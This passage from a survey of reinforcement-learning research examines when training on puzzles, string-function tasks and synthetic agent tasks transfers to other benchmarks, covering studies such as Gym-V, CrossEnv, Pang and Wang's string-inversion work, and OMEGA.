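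One result does favour variety. The model trained on the mixture had only 10,000 Rotation examples, about an eighth as many as the model trained on Rotation alone, yet it scored 12 points higher on that puzzle. Training on the other two puzzles apparently made the Rotation examples more useful, even though neither puzzle alone helped with Rotation. But there was only one run of each kind, so the gap could also mean that the Rotation-only run went badly.

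The mixture did no better than Jigsaw or Rotation alone on the outside benchmarks, but in a smaller 3-billion-parameter model it beat Jigsaw by 1.3 points. The mixture used less than half as many examples in total, so a larger one might have done better in both models.

These outside gains come partly from the prompt, which asked for written reasoning before the answer. On six of the benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 72.9% with that prompt and 74.9% when it answered directly. The Jigsaw model averaged 75.7% with reasoning and 75.2% without. Comparing each model's better average reduces the gain from 2.8 points to 0.8. Much of what the model learned from Jigsaw was how to reason in writing without losing accuracy, which would explain how training on one puzzle can raise outside scores while making the model worse at another puzzle.

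### Transfer between six families

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) compared families of visual tasks. For each of six families, they trained the model on all but two of the family's environments, then tested it on the two held-out environments from every family. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with families ordered by their number of training environments.

| Training family | Environments | Change on its own held-out tasks | Average change on the other five families | Other families where scores fell |
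|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 6 | +6.6 | +1.1 | 3 |
| Cognition | 8 | +16.7 | +3.3 | 0 |
| Logic | 15 | +9.0 | +3.6 | 1 |
| Algorithmic | 19 | +0.9 | +5.6 | 0 |
| Graphs | 21 | +0.1 | +4.7 | 0 |
| Puzzles | 21 | +6.9 | +4.3 | 1 |

Geometry training transferred least. It lowered scores on algorithmic tasks (from 3.6% to 2.5%), graphs (by 0.3 points) and puzzles (from 7.5% to 4.1%). Meng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that many geometry tasks require a single quantity, which a model can estimate directly from the picture, and that this habit fails on tasks that need step-by-step simulation.

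In the table, families with more environments mostly transferred better, but the comparison is unfair to the cognition family, which includes mental rotation and Rubik's cubes. Cognition scores rose by 5 to 17 points after every kind of training, and only the cognition model's average leaves them out. If they are left out for all six models, the eight cognition environments transfer as well as the 21 puzzle environments (3.3 points against 3.2). Geometry still comes last. It had the fewest environments and, if Meng and colleagues are right, the narrowest tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Training on six puzzle environments instead of 21 would help separate the two.

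Cognition ranks first on Meng and colleagues' own measure of transfer, but that measure adds the gain on the training family to the gains on the other families. It also counts every drop in performance as zero, which inflates geometry's result.

As in Reasoning Gym, the scores depended heavily on the test. Logic scores rose by 6 to 10 points whichever family the model trained on, even graphs, where training barely improved performance on held-out graph tasks. This looks more like a general benefit, such as giving readable answers or working in steps, than six different skills. The families also overlap. Finding the largest island on a grid counts as geometry, but finding the largest connected component of a grid, which is the same problem, counts as graphs.

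A second set of experiments trained the model on one of four games played over many moves. Training on one game raised the average return on another in 11 of 12 cases, so even a single environment can help in others. In the remaining case, training on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a frozen lake without falling through holes, lowered the return on the tile-merging game 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. The untrained model scored close to zero on most of the games, so the gains may only reflect learning to make legal moves.

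### Agents and the similarity of tasks

DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) directly compares training data for agents, which are models that act by calling tools, such as a flight-search program, and reading the results. Reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks alone improved several tool-use benchmarks, while reinforcement learning on code and search alone did not. Simply training on more tasks was therefore not enough. But the synthetic tasks also gave the model practice in using a range of tools, which is what the benchmarks measure, so the similarity between the tasks and the benchmarks explains the result at least as well as the variety of the tasks does.

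In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure resemblance. They generated tasks that combine several simulated services. A travel task might require the agent to book a flight and a hotel, then reserve a restaurant that fits the arrival time and the hotel's location. Training on 2,954 tasks raised Qwen3-8B's score on DeepPlanning, a test of planning under constraints, from 1.7% to 10.8%, and its score on Claw-Eval, a test of general assistant work, from 14.4% to 23.6%.

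Yu and colleagues then sorted the test tasks into four groups by how similar their instructions were to the training instructions. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models both improved on average even in the least similar group of each benchmark, and gains did not consistently increase with similarity. If the models had only learned to repeat familiar tasks, their gains should have been concentrated in the most similar group.

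How much this establishes depends on what text similarity measures. The usual method is to have a separate model convert each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

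ReSyn applied this method to short problem descriptions and found that a similarity of about 0.8 or more usually meant the same task. The average similarity between GSM8K and ReSyn's training problems was 0.36, and the closest 1% of pairs scored about 0.58. Close copies of GSM8K problems therefore seem to be rare in the training data.

The method detects shared subjects and wording well but can miss a shared procedure. Finding the shortest drive between two towns and finding the cheapest chain of flights between two airports are worded differently, yet the same algorithm solves both. Conversely, two requests to book a restaurant may look almost identical even though one takes a single search and the other requires the agent to reconcile three calendars. Nearly all agent tasks also share a routine that their instructions don't reveal, which is to choose a tool, fill in its arguments correctly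 and use the result. Practice at that routine would raise scores in every similarity group.

The grouping is also relative, so the least similar quarter of a benchmark about bookings may still consist of booking tasks. Yu and colleagues' result is good evidence that the gains extend to tasks with unfamiliar wording, but the agent may already have practised the procedures those tasks require.

Their comparison of tasks that use one environment with tasks that combine several is less conclusive. From the same starting point, the model trained on combined tasks scored 7.5% on DeepPlanning and the model trained on single-environment tasks scored 6.7%, a difference of one task out of 120. On Claw-Eval, the scores were 20.0% and 15.4%, a difference of nine tasks out of 195, or a little over one standard error.

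Another of their tests avoids the problem of wording because it defines distance by the environments each task uses. Some test tasks combined environments that had appeared together in training, while others combined familiar environments in new ways. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose by 28 points on the familiar combinations and 16 on the new ones. More than half of the gain carried over, but the model had already practised with every environment in the new combinations.

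## Inverting string functions: a learned method that fails on harder versions

When a model fails on unfamiliar tasks, as *CrossEnv*'s agent sometimes did, its score alone doesn't show whether it applied its usual procedure badly or stopped using it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) built a task that shows which happened. Their trained model solved about 90% of problems on functions it had not seen, mostly by a sound method. On the hardest version, it used that method only half the time and scored 6%.

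### Two ways to work backwards

Each problem gives the model the Python code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with a target output. The model has to find inputs that produce the target. Several inputs can lead to the same output, and the training problems require two.

One of the functions replaces each digit with its absolute difference from the next digit, comparing the last digit with the first. Suppose the target is 1322 and the input digits are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Then $a$ and $b$ differ by 1, $b$ and $c$ by 3, $c$ and $d$ by 2, and $d$ and $a$ by 2. These steps start and end at $a$, so the steps up must cancel the steps down, which is possible only if the steps of 1 and 3 go one way and both steps of 2 go the other. Starting at 4 and going down first gives 4, 3, 0, 2, so 4302 is a solution. Starting at 5 gives another solution, 5413.

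Pang and Wang call this *derivation*. The alternative is *enumeration*, in which the model guesses a whole string, applies the function to it, and tries another if the output is wrong. Only 12 of the 10,000 four-digit strings produce 1322. A model that counted up from 0000 would reach the first solution, 0142, on its 143rd try and the second, 1253, on its 1,254th. Even at ten tokens per try, it would hit the 8,192-token limit per answer before finding the second.

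### From 90% to 6%

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions, with outputs of four to six digits, and held out six others. They deliberately chose held-out functions that share building blocks with the training functions, so the score of about 90% shows success on closely related functions. A language model judge classified 85% of the answers as derivation, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 answers.

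The harder tests changed the problems in four ways:

- asking for three to six solutions instead of two;
- using outputs of six to ten digits;
- making both of these changes together;
- using new functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input.

The model scored above 80% when it only had to find more solutions. On the other three tests, it used derivation in fewer than half of its answers. In most failures, it guessed strings repeatedly until the answer reached the token limit.

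The length-changing test is harder in several ways. Pang and Wang's sample problem has a nine-digit output and requires three solutions, and all six functions use remainders after division by 5. The drop to 6% therefore can't be attributed to the change in length alone.

Pang and Wang then trained a second model on an equal mix of the original problems and functions with exactly one solution, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. The added functions are less like the tests, which ask for several solutions. Both models scored 91% to 92% on the ordinary held-out functions but differed greatly on the length-changing ones.

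| Length-changing test | Original problems only | With one-solution functions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, main run | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| Accuracy, average of three runs | 5.3% | 21.7% |
| Answers using derivation, main run | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| Answers using derivation, average of three runs | 48.3% | 93.3% |

The difference in average accuracy is about eight standard errors, so variation between training runs can't explain it. A wider range of functions doesn't explain it either, because the model did not improve on the harder tests when Pang and Wang added 18 more many-solution functions instead.

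That control is also evidence that the one-solution functions didn't help merely by giving practice in the remainder arithmetic that the length-changing functions require. Many of the one-solution functions give that practice because they add a constant to each digit, but 17 of the 18 extra many-solution functions add a constant too, and they didn't help.

The change of method accounts for only part of the recovery. Even if all of the first model's 6% came from answers that used derivation, those answers scored only 12.5% (6.0/0.48). At that success rate, the model would have scored about 11% if it had used derivation as often as the second model. The second model scored 25%, so it must also have carried out its derivations better. This estimate assumes that derivation would have worked equally well on the problems where the first model guessed.

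### Information gained per step

Pang and Wang explain the results by how much each step of reasoning narrows the search. If $S$ of $N$ candidates are solutions, finding one requires

$$D = \log_2\frac{N}{S}$$

bits of information, where one bit halves the number of candidates. For the target 1322, this is $\log_2(10{,}000/12)$, or about 9.7 bits. Noticing that the first two digits differ by 1 cuts the candidates from 10,000 to 1,800, which is worth about 2.5 bits. Rejecting one guess leaves 9,999 candidates and is worth about 0.0001 bits.

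If each step chooses among at most $b$ options, $T$ steps provide at most $T\log_2 b$ bits, and this total must be at least $D$. Longer outputs usually raise $D$ while the token limit keeps $T$ fixed, so a method that gains little information per step fails first.

The reward depends only on the final answer, but it can still favour steps that gain more information. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving the problem from its current point in the reasoning. Pang and Wang show that the ideal credit for a step is the change in $p$. If the model would succeed 30% of the time before writing down the right equations and 60% of the time afterwards, the ideal credit for that step is 0.3. A failed guess barely changes $p$, so its ideal credit is close to zero.

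GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, so the average update over many attempts favours useful steps. Functions with only one solution should strengthen this effect because lucky guesses are rare. With four digits, only one of the 10,000 possible strings works, and identifying it takes 13.3 bits of information.

This argument explains which steps earn reward on the training problems, but it doesn't prove that the model will use the same steps on unfamiliar functions, so the further experiments matter more. Pang and Wang cut the token limit to about 5,000 in one run and banned certain digits from the solutions in another. Both changes make guessing less effective and made the model use derivation more on the harder tests. Neither run matched the overall accuracy of the model trained on the equal mix.

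Training on three one-solution problems for every original problem produced the most derivation but lower accuracy than the equal mix. Pang and Wang examined 128 problems on which models trained on different mixtures disagreed. The model with the most one-solution training made mistakes in carrying out its method on 33% of them, compared with 24% for the equal-mix model. It had also had less practice at giving several solutions, and on 12% of the problems it gave fewer than required.

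Pang and Wang also tested whether a simple classifier could predict a model's method from its internal activity. For the model trained only on the original problems, the classifier beat a strict baseline before the model had written any reasoning. For the model trained on the equal mix, it did so only after the model had written its analysis of the function. They suggest that the first model may choose a method before analysing the function. But that model had already read the code in the prompt, so it could also have analysed the function without writing the analysis.

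### Learning to combine functions

The string functions in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* inspired Pang and Wang's task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model predict the functions' outputs from their inputs, rather than invert them, and found much better generalisation. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions. The model solved problems with the code in view, then trained on its own correct solutions with the code removed. After that, prompts identified each function only by a name such as "func_16", which removes repeated neighbouring letters.

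They then used RLVR to train the model on pairs of functions, where the output of one becomes the input of the other. The test combined functions that had not appeared in this second stage. Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. RLVR on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90% but left accuracy on chains of three near zero. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions to pairs never exceeded 2.6% accuracy on chains of three.

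The model's accuracy still fell faster as chains got longer than a constant error rate would predict. After training on pairs, it solved 64% of pairs, which implies 80% accuracy per function if errors are independent (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). At that rate it would solve 51% of chains of three, but it solved 27%. Some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model lost track of the order. The ScaleLogic models also failed on deep proofs sooner than accumulated errors would predict.

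On chains of five functions, the model scored 4 points higher after RLVR than before with one attempt, and about 25 points higher with 1,024 attempts. This widening lead is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found on competition mathematics. Yuan and colleagues argue that new skills are hard to see on such benchmarks because the base model can already solve most of the problems.

The result is strong evidence that RLVR enabled the model to do more than it could after the first stage, but it is less clear whether the skill was new to Llama. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in its pretraining data, and the first stage trained it only on single functions. After that stage, the model ignored the nesting entirely in more than half of its failures on chains of three. RLVR may therefore have restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed. Researchers could test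 this by giving the original Llama the code and asking it to solve the same chains.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids the problem by using a model whose pretraining data is fully known. The model learned basic rules for rewriting strings of symbols and was then trained with a reward for correct final answers. It then solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. This makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning can build new combinations of known steps.

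Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to chain skills may depend on where training starts. In *Select and Improve*, a model that could solve the separate parts still needed supervised examples of chaining before reinforcement learning helped. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs of functions, some of which their model could already solve, so it had successes to learn from. *Composition-RL* (2026) also started with pairs, joining two problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems.

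Yuan and colleagues also tested transfer to the number game Countdown, using models that had no reinforcement learning on it. A model with basic training in both strings and Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems. RLVR on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model trained on pairs of string functions but without the basic Countdown training failed completely.

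Practice in combining string functions therefore helped with a very different task, but only when the model already knew the basics. Yuan and colleagues suggest that *Logic-RL*'s puzzles helped with mathematics in the same way, by teaching the model to combine skills it had learned in pretraining. Longer reasoning could also explain part of the Countdown gain, since problems with more steps encourage longer answers. A comparison at equal answer length would separate the two explanations.

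### The shape of a Countdown solution

A chain can get longer without changing its structure. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) therefore tested longer problems and new structures separately. They used Countdown because every solution can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. Replacing the numbers with letters gives a pattern, so 9/3 + 1 becomes A/B + C.

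Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on puzzles with three and four numbers. Within 32 attempts, they solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles.

To test the model on new structures, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training data. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, first the three-number one and then the longer ones. Before training, it could already write such expressions but very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, so training taught it when to use them.

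Some patterns were harder than others of the same length. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 through 8/(3 − 8/3), because the bracket equals 1/3. A model writing this solution from left to right has to choose "8 divided by" before it has written the bracket that makes the division useful. Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck". The table shows how often the models were correct when they used each four-number pattern.

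| Main operation and position of the three-number part | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division, three-number part first | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division, two numbers on each side | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division, three-number part last | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction, three-number part first | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction, two numbers on each side | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction, three-number part last | 73% | 76% | 86% |

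Balanced expressions were the most reliable in every model. The lookahead problem is clear only in the smallest model, where scores were 16 points lower for division and 8 points lower for subtraction when the complex part came last. In the larger models the differences are at most 3 points, and in one case the score was higher with the complex part last. The models can try out calculations before writing the final expression, which may be how the larger ones avoid the problem.

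### New combinations and new ideas

*OMEGA* distinguishes three kinds of generalisation, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. *Exploratory* generalisation applies a known method to a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on octagons. *Compositional* generalisation combines methods learned separately. *Transformative* generalisation requires a different approach from the one that worked in training.

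One transformative test asks how many words of length $n$ can be made from three letters, each used at most $n-1$ times. The training problems encourage listing cases, which soon becomes unmanageable. It is much easier to count all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that use only one letter. For $n=5$, that leaves 243 − 3 = 240.

The OMEGA team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each experiment. On zebra puzzles, where the model started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. Training often raised accuracy substantially on two separate skills, but in most cases accuracy on problems combining them rose by about 6 points or less. Scores on the transformative tests mostly stayed low, often at 0%.

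*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, had much more success with combinations. The model had to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside polygons and report an object's position at a given time. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test against a physics engine.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six kinds of simple scene, including rotating containers, moving containers, gravity and multiple objects. Its success rate stayed close to zero for much of training, then jumped to about 70% near step 200. The table gives approximate results after training.

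| Test scenes | Programs passing every test |
|---|---|
| Basic scenes, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy variants | 50–75% |
| Medium variants | 15–50% |
| Hard variants | under 10% |
| New combinations, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly repeating paths | near 0% |

The model had almost never solved the new combinations before training. Yuan and colleagues attribute OMEGA's weak results to the lack of combined problems in its training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bouncing-object training didn't include combined scenes either.

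Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how the skills fit together. A programmer can write one piece of code for gravity and another for a moving container, then use both in the same simulation. Mathematical methods often have to change before they can work together. In one of OMEGA's examples, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial. The combined test asks for the greatest common divisor of these two polynomials:

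$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$$

$$x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, which has no real roots. A model that listed the real roots of each polynomial would find 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, and wrongly answer that they share no factor. To solve the problem, a model has to adapt one of its methods, for example by applying the procedure for whole numbers to polynomials. Reinforcement learning did not improve performance on this combination. This result fits Sun and colleagues' explanation, though the two studies also used different models and subject areas.

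### What an average score hides

Pang and Wang's two models both score 91% to 92% on an ordinary held-out test, and only the harder versions show that one of them often stops using its method. An average can also hide a loss. In OMEGA, training on ordinary matrix-rank problems raised the score on similar problems by 56 points but lowered the score on unconventional ones from 70% to about 40%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the average would have risen by 13 points.

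Similarity between training and test tasks doesn't reliably predict whether a method will carry over. Sun and colleagues also tested puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tapes. The target puzzles asked for a factory that accepts any tape containing a given sequence of colours. Training first on puzzles about repeating colour patterns led to near mastery of the target puzzles. Training first on puzzles that compare numbers, with colours as binary digits, did not lead to near mastery, although these puzzles were about as difficult as the repeating-pattern ones and used the same game and programming language. The repeating-pattern puzzles, like the target puzzles, involved searching the tape for a pattern.

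Pang and Wang's mathematics results show that an average over benchmarks may be a poor measure of such differences. Without any mathematics training, the model trained on the equal mix averaged 39.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 35.1% for the original Qwen model and 35.9% for the model trained only on many-solution functions. Nearly nine tenths of the 4.7-point gain over the original comes from the small AIME and AMC tests. When all problems are weighted equally, the model solved about 27 more than the original out of roughly 1,550, a gain of 1.7 points, or about one standard error. The same training had quadrupled accuracy on the length-changing functions.
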